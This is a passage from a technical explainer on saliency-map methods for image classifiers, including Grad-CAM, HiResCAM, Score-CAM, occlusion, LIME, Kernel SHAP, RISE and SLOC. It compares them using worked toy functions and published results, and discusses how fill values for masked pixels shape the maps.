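f(x) = Σₖ wₖ × (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aᵏ(i, j) = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ [Σₖ wₖ Aᵏ(i, j)].

The bracketed term is the CAM score of cell (i, j). Only the order of the sums has changed, so the cell scores add up to the logit, apart from the constant factor 1/Z. CAM therefore satisfies the completeness axiom over grid cells, with a baseline in which every feature map is zero. That baseline is a state inside the network, and there may be no image that produces it.

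Many popular networks of the time did not end in the global average pooling and single linear layer that class activation maps require. Zhou and colleagues removed the fully connected layers from AlexNet and VGG, added a convolutional layer and global average pooling, and fine-tuned the modified networks on 1.3 million images. The share of images that VGG misclassified rose from 31.2% to 33.4%, and AlexNet's rose from 42.6% to 51.1%. The maps explain the modified networks, so they cannot show what the original classifiers relied on.

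### Grad-CAM, step by step

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, made retraining unnecessary by taking the weights from gradients. Their method has five steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the logit with respect to every cell of every feature map in the chosen layer, usually the last convolutional one.
2. Average the gradients over each feature map to get its weight, αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂f/∂Aᵏ(i, j).
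3. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results.
4. Replace negative values with zero.
5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells.

This takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. In a network with the final layers CAM requires, the map is the same as CAM's, apart from scale.

Selvaraju and colleagues checked the maps against occlusion, which covers patches of the image and records the change in the score. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation with occlusion was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Even with the higher correlation, Grad-CAM and occlusion often identified different patches as important.

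Every step after the first can hide something. The last step, interpolation, hides how little detail the map contains. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell of a 14-by-14 grid covers 256 pixels, and interpolation turns the cells into smooth blobs. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that such a map can locate a cat without showing why the network chose "tiger cat". They therefore multiply it, pixel by pixel, by a guided backpropagation map, which brings out the stripes. The product, called Guided Grad-CAM, is zero wherever either map is zero, so it leaves out anything that either map leaves out.

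Enlarging the grid also assumes that each cell represents the part of the image beneath it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls this "a huge leap of trust", but accepts it as roughly right because convolutions preserve location. However, a cell in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 can draw on an area of 196 by 196 pixels, about 77% of the image, while its score is assigned to a square of only 16 by 16. In experiments with a classifier that could not use the lower part of the image, maps of this kind still marked that part.

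Step 4 removes evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that negative cells probably belong to other classes, and they found that maps made without this step sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class. A user can recover some of the lost evidence by reversing the sign of the gradients, which produces a second map of regions whose removal should raise the class score. *Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps* (2024) criticises the standard map for omitting these regions.

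The usual display rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, so it doesn't show how strong the evidence was. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "tiger cat" almost none. The Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" still marked the cat. They present this as robustness to adversarial noise, but a reader who saw only that map could not tell that the network had given a cat almost no probability. Even the values before rescaling can mislead. *Integrated feature analysis* reports a model that distinguished cats from dogs with 99% accuracy, yet its activations for "dog" were higher for one photograph of a cat than for a correctly classified photograph of a dog.

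The choice of layer also affects what a map shows. Singh, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Integrative CAM* that maps of the final layer often neglect important features from intermediate layers, so they combine several layers. In a network such as VGG-16, everything that affects the prediction passes through the last convolutional layer, so evidence from earlier layers is still present there. However, the map loses the exact position of that evidence and its form, such as whether the network responded to an edge, a texture or a colour. Moving Grad-CAM to an earlier layer does not solve this. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps then distinguish much less well between classes.

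### What averaging hides, and HiResCAM

Step 2 gives every cell of a feature map the same weight, even where the gradients differ. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, show that this can make Grad-CAM highlight places the network did not use. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient before adding up the feature maps:

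HiResCAM(i, j) = Σₖ ∂f/∂Aᵏ(i, j) × Aᵏ(i, j).

A single feature map with four cells is enough to show the difference.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient | 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| HiResCAM | 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The average gradient is (3 + 0 + 0 − 1)/4 = 0.5, so Grad-CAM marks both active cells equally. HiResCAM gives them 3 and −1, showing that the second active cell counts against the class. If the only later layer is fully connected and has no bias, the logit is the sum of the HiResCAM scores, 3 − 1 = 2. However, a display that discards negative values would leave the second active cell blank, making it indistinguishable from the two inactive cells.

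Averaging can also erase evidence for the class. Suppose the gradients in the two inactive cells were −2 instead of 0. The logit would still be 2, because those cells contribute nothing. But the average gradient would be −0.5, so Grad-CAM's scores for both active cells would be negative, and step 4 would leave its map empty. HiResCAM's scores would not change.

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM gives a cell a positive score exactly when that cell raises the logit, provided that a single fully connected layer follows the network's last convolutional layer. The logit is then f(x) = Σ w × A + c, where the sum runs over all cells of all feature maps, w is the weight of activation A, and c is the bias. The gradient with respect to each activation is its weight, so a cell's HiResCAM score is the sum of its terms w × A across the feature maps. The scores add up to f(x) − c, so HiResCAM satisfies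 the completeness axiom with the same internal baseline as CAM.

The guarantee also covers networks with global average pooling before the fully connected layer, including standard ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets. In these networks, the gradient is the same at every position in a feature map, so averaging loses no information, and CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps after rescaling. The guarantee does not cover networks that end in several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16 and AlexNet, or earlier layers of any network. HiResCAM multiplies the gradient by the input, with feature maps as the input instead of pixels, so saturation becomes a problem again when the remaining layers are not linear. Even where the guarantee holds, it applies to grid cells and does not establish which pixels produced their activations.

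To see how much averaging matters in practice, Draelos and Carin trained variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without global average pooling. Crowd workers then compared the ResNet's Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for 250 pairs of an image and a class. For 16 of the 20 classes, they more often judged Grad-CAM's highlight to be larger. For potted plants, however, they judged HiResCAM's highlight larger in 68% of comparisons and Grad-CAM's in 22%. In one example, Grad-CAM's map suggested that the network had used only the plant to recognise it, whereas HiResCAM's showed that it had also used other parts of the image. Averaging therefore usually spreads a map over places the network did not use, which lowers soundness, but it can also lower coverage.

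Grad-CAM's larger highlights also matched object outlines slightly better on average, but Draelos and Carin reject such overlap as a test of an explanation.

### Grad-CAM++ and small feature maps

Averaging also favours patterns that cover a large area. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with three feature maps of 80 cells each, in which 15, 4 and 2 cells are active. Each active cell has an activation of 1 and a gradient of 1, and all other gradients are 0. Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest pattern appears 7.5 times fainter than the largest, although every active cell affects the score equally. This could explain why Grad-CAM maps sometimes show only one of several dogs in a photograph.

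Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients. It derives the weighting from second and third derivatives, which become simple when the network after the feature maps consists of linear layers and ReLUs and the method explains the exponential of the logit. For a cell with gradient g in a feature map whose activations sum to T, the coefficient is 1/(2 + gT). In the example, the three weights become 15/17, 4/6 and 2/4, apart from a common factor. The largest is now less than twice the smallest. (Chattopadhyay and colleagues make all three equal in their illustration, by choosing the coefficients by hand.)

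The method still gives each feature map a single weight. In the four-cell example above, it ignores the gradient of −1 and marks both active cells equally, as Grad-CAM does. Chattopadhyay and colleagues wanted maps that capture "the entire object in completeness", a different aim from coverage.

### Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM

Two other methods obtain the weights without gradients. In *Score-CAM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) found feature maps whose gradient weights were misleading. In one photograph, the feature map covering the head had the largest weight of the three they compared, but keeping only the region it highlighted raised the class score the least. Score-CAM measures each map's effect on the class score directly. It enlarges the map to the size of the image, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, multiplies the image by it, and records how far the class score of the masked image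 exceeds that of a baseline. A softmax turns these differences into weights that add up to 1, and the rest of the procedure follows Grad-CAM.

Score-CAM weights feature maps with a softmax, which returns only positive numbers, so even a feature map whose region lowers the class score gets a positive weight. In a network whose activations are never negative, Score-CAM therefore cannot represent evidence against the class, and it adds a little of that evidence to the map as if it were support.

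Wang and colleagues tested the maps on 2,000 ImageNet images by keeping the half of each image's pixels with the highest map values and blanking the rest. The probability of the class fell by 31.5% on average with Score-CAM and by 47.8% with Grad-CAM. It rose in 30.6% of images with Score-CAM and in 19.6% with Grad-CAM. The test suits Score-CAM, which chooses its weights by masking the image and measuring the remaining score. It also measures sufficiency more than coverage, because a map can keep the probability high while omitting a second region that would have been enough alone.

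Ablation-CAM, which Desai and Ramaswamy introduced in 2020, removes feature maps inside the network instead of masking the image. It sets one feature map to zero, reruns the remaining layers, and uses the relative drop in the class score as the weight:

weightₖ = (f(x) − f(x without feature map k)) / f(x).

If the remaining layers are linear, removing a feature map has the same effect whichever others are present, so these weights are proportional to exact Shapley values. *Towards Better Explanations* (2021) proves that its method, LIFT-CAM, also gives Shapley values in that case. In the paper's test on 500 images with VGG-16, whose remaining layers are not linear, the cosine similarity between LIFT-CAM's weights and estimated Shapley values was 0.98 at the last convolutional layer and 0.88 two layers earlier.

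Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM both need the network's internal activations, so they are model-specific even though they use no gradients. They are also slow, because they run all or part of the network once per feature map.

The either-patch and both-patches functions show how the choice of weights changes the result. Suppose each patch has its own feature map of four cells and activates one of them to a value of 1. The later layers then compute the function from the two activations. The table gives the scores of the two cells when both patches are visible.

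| Method | Either-patch function | Both-patches function |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | (0, 0) | (¼, ¼) |
| HiResCAM | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Score-CAM | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| Ablation-CAM | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM fail to mark either patch of the either-patch function because of saturation. Ablation-CAM uses no gradients but also fails, because removing one patch leaves the score unchanged. Score-CAM marks both patches, but it produces the same map for the both-patches function. There, neither patch raises the score alone, and the softmax turns the two zero differences into equal weights of ½.

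*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) also distinguishes Grad-CAM, which identifies feature maps that locally support a score, from Score-CAM, which identifies masks that preserve it. *FD-CAM* (2022) combines gradient-based and score-based weights, aiming to make Grad-CAM more faithful without losing its ability to tell classes apart.

### Completeness as a rule for choosing the weights

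In *Expected Grad-CAM*, Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2024) examined whether saturation affects Grad-CAM on real photographs. They gradually faded 25 ImageNet photographs in and recorded the outputs of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet. The class scores levelled off while the images were still very faint, and the activations of the last convolutional layer levelled off later. The sample is small, but it suggests that saturation is common in photographs, unlike in the handwritten digits that Shrikumar and colleagues studied.

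The proposed remedy, Expected Grad-CAM, changes only how Grad-CAM obtains its weights. It draws many reference images, or baselines, from a dataset, blends each with the input image in a random proportion, and adds slight noise. For each blend, it computes the gradient of the class score with respect to the feature maps and multiplies it by a term for the difference between the input and the baseline. It then averages these products over all blends and all cells of a feature map to get that map's weight. This is a version of integrated gradients with many baselines instead of one, so a feature that matches one baseline can still receive credit from the others.

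In 2026, Buono and colleagues published the theory behind the method as *Not All CAMs Are Complete*. It treats several gradient-based methods as special cases that differ in how they perturb the image, and it looks for the weights with the lowest infidelity. Infidelity measures how well a map predicts the effect of perturbations. If a perturbation subtracts an amount dᵢ from each input i, and the map assigns input i an effect of φᵢ per unit, then

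infidelity = average over perturbations of (Σ dᵢφᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − d)])².

The paper proves that completeness is necessary and sufficient for the optimal weights, and that variants based on SmoothGrad, which violate it, are therefore suboptimal. Completeness here means the completeness axiom, not coverage or complete pixel sets. In the 2024 version, the condition is Σ dᵢφᵢ = f(x) − f(x − d), which is the axiom with the perturbed image as the baseline.

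The condition allows the values φᵢ to differ from one perturbation to the next, but a saliency map must use the same values for all of them. No single map can satisfy the condition for every perturbation of the either-patch function. Hiding either patch alone does not change the output, so each patch would need a score of 0, but hiding both lowers the output by 1, so the scores would also need to add up to 1. If these three perturbations are equally likely, the map with the lowest infidelity gives each patch ⅓. Its total of ⅔ violates the ordinary completeness axiom for a baseline with both patches hidden. The proof therefore identifies the best map under one measure, which may still be wrong about particular perturbations.

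Expected Grad-CAM has the better scores in the 2024 version, though by varying margins. The scores below are for ImageNet photographs, and the infidelity scores are for VGG-16. The insertion score is high if the class score rises quickly as the highest-ranked pixels appear.

| Method | Infidelity (lower is better) | Insertion, VGG-16 (higher is better) | Insertion, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 8.12 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
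| Integrated Grad-CAM | 8.92 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Smooth Grad-CAM++ | 7.50 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| HiResCAM | 5.73 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Score-CAM | 7.39 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Expected Grad-CAM | 4.99 | 0.65 | 0.87 |

The low infidelity is unsurprising, since the method is designed to minimise it. The other rows only weakly support the idea that completeness is the key property. Integrated Grad-CAM uses integrated gradients with a fixed baseline, which satisfy completeness, yet its infidelity is higher than that of Smooth Grad-CAM++, one of the SmoothGrad variants that are suboptimal under the theory. Satisfying the axiom was therefore not enough for a good result, though this doesn't contradict the proof, which compares methods with an optimum rather than with each other. The choice of perturbations seems to matter at least as much. On ResNet-50, the insertion scores of Grad-CAM and Expected Grad-CAM are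 almost the same.

In Buono and colleagues' timings, Expected Grad-CAM took about 19 times as long as Grad-CAM, Score-CAM about 43 times and Ablation-CAM about 50 times. Expected Grad-CAM keeps Grad-CAM's other steps, including a single weight per feature map, so it would also mark the two active cells of the four-cell example equally. It also discards negative values from the final map. The scores in the displayed map need not add up to any particular total, even if the weights come from a calculation that satisfies the completeness axiom.

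Buono and colleagues also want a map to contain as few features as possible, and only stable ones that the network uses for similar images too. They criticise other methods for highlighting the sky in a photograph labelled "lakeside", saying that sky has nothing to do with the label. But a classifier may well use the sky to recognise a lakeside.

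## How perturbation methods work from outputs alone

One can test whether a classifier uses the sky to recognise a lakeside using only its outputs, by covering the sky, running the classifier again and measuring how far the class score falls. Perturbation methods repeat this test many times on one photograph and build a saliency map from the results. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 such methods by three choices: what replaces the removed features, which output of the model the method examines, and how it condenses many outputs into scores. Any combination is possible, and Covert and colleagues obtained more than 60 new methods by mixing the choices of existing ones. The model-free methods below all examine the class score, so they differ mainly in what replaces the removed features and how they calculate the scores.

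The same notation describes all of these methods. A mask m assigns each region 1 if it stays visible and 0 if the fill value replaces it, and F(m) is the class score of the masked image. F(m) equals f(x) when every region is visible and f(b) when none is.

### Occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether a classifier located the object in a photograph or relied on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The usual map shows the drop in the class score,

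Aᵢ = f(x) − F(mask that hides the square centred on pixel i).

In a photograph of a Pomeranian, the probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. Zeiler and Fergus also recorded the most probable class at each position, which changed to "tennis ball" when the square covered the face but left the ball visible. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to lettering, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel, so inspecting only that feature map would have misidentified the part of the image that mattered most to the classification.

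Occlusion runs the network once for each position of the square that covers part of the image, so the number of runs depends on the step size. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) moved a 29 × 29 pixel square in steps of 3 pixels, which takes 66 × 66 = 4,356 runs. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used a 64 × 64 pixel square and steps of 8 pixels, which takes only 441 runs but gives a coarser map.

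Occluding one patch at a time gives (0, 0) for the either-patch function, because the remaining patch is enough for the full score. It gives (1, 1) for the both-patches function, because hiding either patch removes the entire gain over the baseline. The two scores for the both-patches function add up to 2, although that gain was only 1.

Haddad and colleagues built a photographic counterpart of the either-patch function by placing two identical indigo buntings side by side. The model's response for "indigo bunting" was 0.9999 for the whole image, and 0.9992 or 0.9955 with one half masked, depending on which half. Scoring each bird by the drop in the response when it is hidden would therefore give 0.0007 and 0.0044, although either bird alone is enough for an almost certain prediction.

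### LIME and Kernel SHAP

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, hides several regions at once. It first divides the image into d superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels of similar colour. It then greys out random sets of superpixels, runs the classifier on each masked image and fits a linear model to the outputs:

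F(m) ≈ c + Σⱼ aⱼmⱼ.

The coefficient aⱼ becomes the score of every pixel in superpixel j. Masked images closer to the original carry more weight in the fit, and a penalty pushes as many coefficients as possible to zero. The penalty makes the map easier to read but can erase regions that made a small contribution.

Agarwal and Nguyen used LIME's default settings of 50 superpixels and 1,000 masks. Fifty superpixels allow about 10¹⁵ different masks, so the fit uses only a tiny fraction of them. They found that changing only the random seed could noticeably change the map for the same image.

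The two example functions have only four masks, so it is easy to fit the linear model to all of them. If all four count equally, a patch's score is the average output when the patch is visible minus the average output when it is hidden. That is 1 − ½ = ½ for the either-patch function and ½ − 0 = ½ for the both-patches function. The constant c is ¼ for the first and −¼ for the second, but a saliency map shows only the patch scores. For both functions, the linear model is off by ¼ on every mask, which indicates that it describes neither function well.

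LIME's weighting can change this result. If the weight of the fully hidden image falls to zero, the linear model can match the other three outputs exactly, and its scores become (0, 0) and (1, 1), as with occlusion. Whether LIME detects redundant evidence therefore depends partly on how quickly the weights decline with distance from the original image.

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses the same kind of regression but chooses the weights so that the coefficients are Shapley values. A region's Shapley value is the average rise in F when the region appears, taken over every order in which the regions could appear. In the either-patch function, F rises by 1 when the first patch appears and then stays there. In the both-patches function, F rises by 1 only when the second patch appears. Each patch comes first in half of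 the orders, so each has a Shapley value of ½ in both functions.

If s of the d regions are visible, the weight of the mask is

(d − 1) / (C(d, s) × s × (d − s)),

where C(d, s) is the number of masks with s visible regions. The weight becomes infinite when s is 0 or d, which means that the fit must reproduce f(b) and f(x) exactly. The scores therefore satisfy the completeness axiom by construction, unlike LIME's.

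Exact Shapley values require all 2ᵈ masks, so Kernel SHAP samples them, and the user chooses the number of model runs. Covert and colleagues classify it as a method that fills in missing features with values from other examples and averages the outputs, so 1,000 masks with 20 replacement images each take 20,000 runs.

### RISE

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) dispenses with both the superpixels and the regression. Petsiuk and colleagues define the score of a pixel as the average class score over random masks that leave the pixel visible. With N masks M₁, …, M_N, each showing any given pixel with probability p, the estimate is

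score of pixel i = (1 / pN) × Σₖ F(Mₖ) × Mₖ(i).

The map is thus a sum of the masks themselves, each weighted by the class score it produced.

Masking every pixel independently would create far too many possible masks, and Petsiuk and colleagues warn that scattered changes can make a classifier's output swing erratically. They instead draw a random grid of 7 by 7 cells, each visible with probability ½, smoothly enlarge it to slightly more than the image's size, and crop it at a random position so that the cell borders fall in different places each time. They used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, running the network once per mask.

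In one example, ResNet-50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep. The RISE map for "cow" marked the black sheep, and the map for "sheep" marked the white ones. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few black sheep.

With half the patches visible on average, RISE gives (1, 1) for the either-patch function, since the output is always 1 when either patch is visible. It gives (½, ½) for the both-patches function, where the output is 1 only if the other patch is also visible. This difference is hard to see in practice because RISE has no natural zero. A third patch that doesn't affect the output would receive the average output over all masks, which is ¾ for the either-patch function and ¼ for the both-patches function. The relevant patches exceed that average by ¼ in both cases, so the two maps would be identical after the usual rescaling from 0 to 1.

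When the class score is a probability, RISE also cannot give a negative score, so evidence against the class shows up only as a below-average value. Weak evidence for or against the class can disappear in sampling noise. A pixel is visible in about 2,000 of 4,000 masks, give or take roughly 32, but the formula divides by the expected number rather than the actual one, so pixel scores would differ by a percent or two by chance even if every masked image had the same class score. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that some maps are noisy, especially when objects vary in size.

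### Soft Local Completeness

In Soft Local Completeness, or SLOC, Haddad and colleagues look for scores that add up correctly in many parts of the image at once. Let r(m) = F(m) − f(b) be the model's response to a masked image. The completeness gap of mask m is the response minus the total score of the visible pixels:

gap(m) = r(m) − Σᵢ aᵢmᵢ.

The completeness axiom requires a gap of zero for only one mask, the one that shows the whole image. SLOC tries to make the gap small for N random masks by minimising the loss

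L = (1 / 2N) × Σₘ gap(m)² / |m|,

where |m| is the number of visible pixels.

Haddad and colleagues illustrate the idea with a photograph of a great grey owl. The response is 0.8 for the whole image and stays at 0.8 when different areas around the owl are blacked out. If no score is negative, all the gaps can be zero only if the full 0.8 lies in the strip that every mask leaves visible. The argument assumes that each mask either shows the whole object or hides all of it, so it doesn't cover cases where part of the object is enough to produce the response.

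Dividing by |m| reflects how much each mask reveals about a single pixel. If only one pixel is visible, it must account for the whole response, but if half the image is visible, there is no reason to favour any pixel in it. With the division, a gradient step spreads the gap evenly over the visible pixels, and for a single mask, a step of size 1 closes it exactly.

The last two terms of the loss are penalties. One is proportional to the absolute size of the scores and favours maps with few marked pixels, and the other favours similar scores for neighbouring pixels. SLOC starts from random scores close to 1 and takes 500 gradient steps. It computes all the network's responses in advance, so these steps do not require running the network again.

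SLOC makes its masks from grids of squares at random offsets, 500 with squares 32 pixels wide and 500 with squares 56 pixels wide. For each image and square size, it first tries 13 values for the probability that a square stays visible, with 50 masks each, and keeps the value that makes the outputs vary most. That adds 1,300 runs to the 1,000 in the main phase. Haddad and colleagues timed the methods on 100 images with a small vision transformer. SLOC took 6.8 seconds per image, or 3.4 seconds with a fixed probability, compared with 9.1 seconds for RISE and 1.0 second for Transformer Attribution.

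For the example functions, take the three masks that show at least one patch, weight them equally and leave out the penalties. The patches have identical roles, so they receive the same score a. Apart from a constant factor, the loss is

- 2(1 − a)² + ½(1 − 2a)² for the either-patch function, with its minimum at a = ¾;
- 2a² + ½(1 − 2a)² for the both-patches function, with its minimum at a = ¼.

The scores are (¾, ¾) and (¼, ¼). Their totals are 1½ and ½, but the completeness axiom requires 1. The total is too high when the patches duplicate each other and too low when both are required. For the either-patch function, the infidelity criterion behind Expected Grad-CAM errs in the opposite direction, giving each patch ⅓. It fits the scores to the drop in the model's output when a region is removed, whereas SLOC fits them to the output when only that region is visible.

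The gaps cannot always close, as the image with two buntings shows. If the classifier's response is close to 1 for each bird alone and for both together, no set of scores satisfies all three conditions. SLOC's map still marked both birds. In another composite image, of an indigo bunting and a goldfinch, the map for "goldfinch" gave the bunting's body negative scores because its presence lowered the goldfinch probability.

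The total of a real SLOC map may not reliably indicate redundancy, because the penalties and the choice of masks also affect it. In the example functions, the penalty on the size of the scores subtracts the same amount in both cases, so it removes a larger share of the weaker scores.

### Meaningful and extremal perturbation

Two mixed methods use the classifier's gradients to choose what to alter, searching for a single informative mask instead of averaging over many random ones.

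Meaningful perturbation, which Fong and Vedaldi introduced in 2017, looks for a small region whose blurring destroys the prediction. Let hᵢ run from 0, where the image is untouched, to 1, where it is fully blurred. The method minimises

λ × Σᵢ hᵢ + class score of the blurred image,

and the resulting h is the saliency map. In the version that Agarwal and Nguyen describe, h has 28 by 28 cells, starts from random values and changes over 300 gradient steps. A smoothness term and small random shifts of the image discourage masks that exploit quirks of the classifier. Each step needs at least one forward and one backward pass.

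Without those two additions, and with λ below 1, the search can go wrong on the either-patch function. The class score stays at 1 until h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1. If h₁ + h₂ starts below 1, the gradient of the class score is zero, so the size term alone shrinks the mask to (0, 0). If it starts above 1, the search ends at (1, 1). Uniform random starts fall on each side half the time, so whether the method finds both patches or neither is a matter of chance.

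In the both-patches function, the class score reaches zero as soon as h₁ + h₂ = 1, and increasing either value further does not lower it. The search could therefore end at (0.8, 0.2) or (0.2, 0.8), depending on where it starts. Two runs on the same image could rank the patches in opposite orders, and neither would show that the model needs both patches in full.

Extremal perturbation searches for the region of a given size that best preserves the class score, and repeats the search at different sizes to find the smallest region that keeps the score above a threshold. *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (Abhishek and Kamath, 2022) explains that the masks come from a family with a guaranteed minimum smoothness, so the method needs no separate smoothness term. If each patch is either fully visible or fully hidden, extremal perturbation marks one patch for the either-patch function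 and two for the both-patches function. The size of the region shows whether one patch suffices, but for the either-patch function the map omits half of the evidence.

Meaningful perturbation looks for pixels that are necessary for the prediction, while extremal perturbation in this form looks for pixels that are sufficient to preserve it. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, tested whether combining the two aims helps. They trained a separate network to produce masks from a classifier's activations, then measured how often the masks failed to locate the object. For a fixed classifier, the error was between 39.7% and 41.2% with only one aim and 35.7% with the best combination. This result fits the example functions, where each aim misses something that the other captures, although locating objects isn't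 the same as explaining a model.

### The example functions side by side

The table groups the methods by the scores they give when both patches are visible. The gradient and relevance-propagation methods explain the one-ReLU versions of the functions, as before.

| Either-patch function | Both-patches function | Model-specific methods | Model-free methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | Plain gradient, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad (almost), LRP with the basic rule | Occlusion, one patch at a time |
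| (½, ½) | (½, ½) | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT with the rescale rule | Kernel SHAP, LIME with equal weights |
| (1, 1) | (½, ½) | – | RISE, with half the patches visible |
| (¾, ¾) | (¼, ¼) | – | SLOC, without penalties |

Some methods in both families miss redundant evidence. The plain gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to the complete image and occlusion measures the effect of a large one, but neither change removes enough to lower the score of the either-patch function. Integrated gradients, Kernel SHAP and LIME find the two patches because they also use images in which most of the evidence is missing. Whether a map covers redundant evidence therefore depends more on which altered images the method uses than on whether it has access to the network's internals.

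Kernel SHAP and equally weighted LIME have the same limitation as integrated gradients, because a map of (½, ½) does not show whether one patch would have been enough. RISE and SLOC give the two functions different scores, but only the overall level differs, and the usual rescaling removes that difference. A user can distinguish the two functions using only outputs by comparing an unscaled occlusion map with Kernel SHAP scores. If the Shapley values are positive and the occlusion scores are zero, the regions duplicate each other.

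### How the segmentation shapes the map

Most perturbation methods score regions and derive pixel scores from them, so the choice of regions affects which evidence appears redundant. If one square covers both patches, occlusion gives it a score of 1 for either function, so the redundancy does not affect the score. Smaller regions can create redundancy. If a classifier needs a wheel but recognises it from either half, hiding the whole wheel lowers the classifier's score, but hiding one half at a time does not.

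Petsiuk and colleagues criticise LIME because its superpixels may not match the regions that matter to the classifier. All pixels in a superpixel receive the same score, so a segment that contains part of a dog and part of a sofa marks both or neither. RISE and SLOC avoid fixed borders by shifting their grids, but their cell size still limits the detail. Haddad and colleagues found that larger squares improved SLOC's results when the highest-ranked pixels were kept in the image, but squares wider than 32 pixels worsened them when those pixels were removed first. They therefore combined two square sizes.

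Agarwal and Nguyen measured how much such settings matter by running occlusion with squares between 5 and 53 pixels wide and comparing the maps for each of 1,000 images. They also compared LIME maps from different random seeds, with 50 and with 150 superpixels. None of the methods produced consistent maps. More superpixels allow finer detail, but the number of possible masks grows exponentially, so the same number of runs covers a much smaller fraction of them.

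### What to put in place of the missing pixels

A fill value should remove information without adding any, but no standard choice does both. Agarwal and Nguyen filled in the outline of each bird in 1,000 photographs in four ways and ran the results through Inception-v3, a standard classifier. One fill came from an inpainter, a generative model that fills a hole in an image with plausible content.

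| What replaced the bird | Images that Inception-v3 still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainted background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Many birds remained recognisable after blurring. On another set of 2,000 photographs, the average probability of the correct class was still 0.32 after Agarwal and Nguyen blurred the entire image. Scores relative to a blurred baseline divide up only the difference f(x) − f(b), so evidence that survives blurring, such as broad shapes and colours, receives no credit even though the scores still add up correctly.

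Noise is not necessarily the best fill despite its low figure, because it can prevent recognition by making the whole image unfamiliar rather than by removing the bird. Some correct answers after inpainting may also be legitimate, since a background of water or branches is evidence about the species.

Unnatural fills can mislead a method even when they remove the object. In one photograph of a freight car, hiding part of the car behind a grey square lowered the class probability from 0.83 to 0.39. When LIME greyed out the background and left the car visible, the probability fell to 0.003. A map built from such images could mark the background as evidence even if the model never used it. Agarwal and Nguyen also examined 100,000 of LIME's greyed-out images, and the classifier assigned about a fifth of them to just three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom).

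Petsiuk and colleagues describe the same hazard when pixels appear on a plain canvas. If the visible region is oval, a classifier may classify the image as a balloon. Blur avoids the sharp edges that cause this, but a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

In an early attempt to solve the problem, Agarwal and Nguyen replaced the usual fills with inpainted content in occlusion, LIME and a variant of meaningful perturbation. Covering places outside the object with a square 53 pixels wide changed the class probability by 0.09 on average when the square was grey and by 0.04 when it was inpainted. Inpainting made the maps more stable in most comparisons, although LIME's maps were more stable with the original grey fill for many images of birds and medium-sized objects. The error in locating objects fell from 41.9% to 39.0% for occlusion and from 28.1%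 to 26.6% for LIME. These gains are modest, and a box around the whole image would have had an error of about 39%.

Inpainting can also make necessary evidence look unimportant, because the inpainter can restore it from the surroundings. In the freight-car photograph, the inpainter completed the missing part of the car, so the classifier lost little. If the both-patches function needed a wheel and a headlight, and an inpainter always restored whichever one was missing, hiding one patch at a time would never lower the score, and occlusion would give (0, 0) instead of (1, 1).

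The inpainter worked less well when a method kept the object and replaced the background. It was trained to fill holes in scenes, and it sometimes added feathers and beaks around the bird. The fill can then supply evidence for the class, which is a problem for methods that look for sufficient pixels.

Covert and colleagues later gave the realistic approach a theoretical basis. They argue that averaging the model's output over everything that could plausibly fill the hole, given the visible pixels, is the only choice consistent with the rules of probability. A single inpainted image is a rough substitute for that average. An earlier method based on the same principle took 70 minutes per explanation for VGG-16, according to Abhishek and Kamath. Averaging doesn't solve the problem of the wheel and the headlight, because if the visible pixels almost guarantee a wheel, averaging over plausible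 images also restores it.

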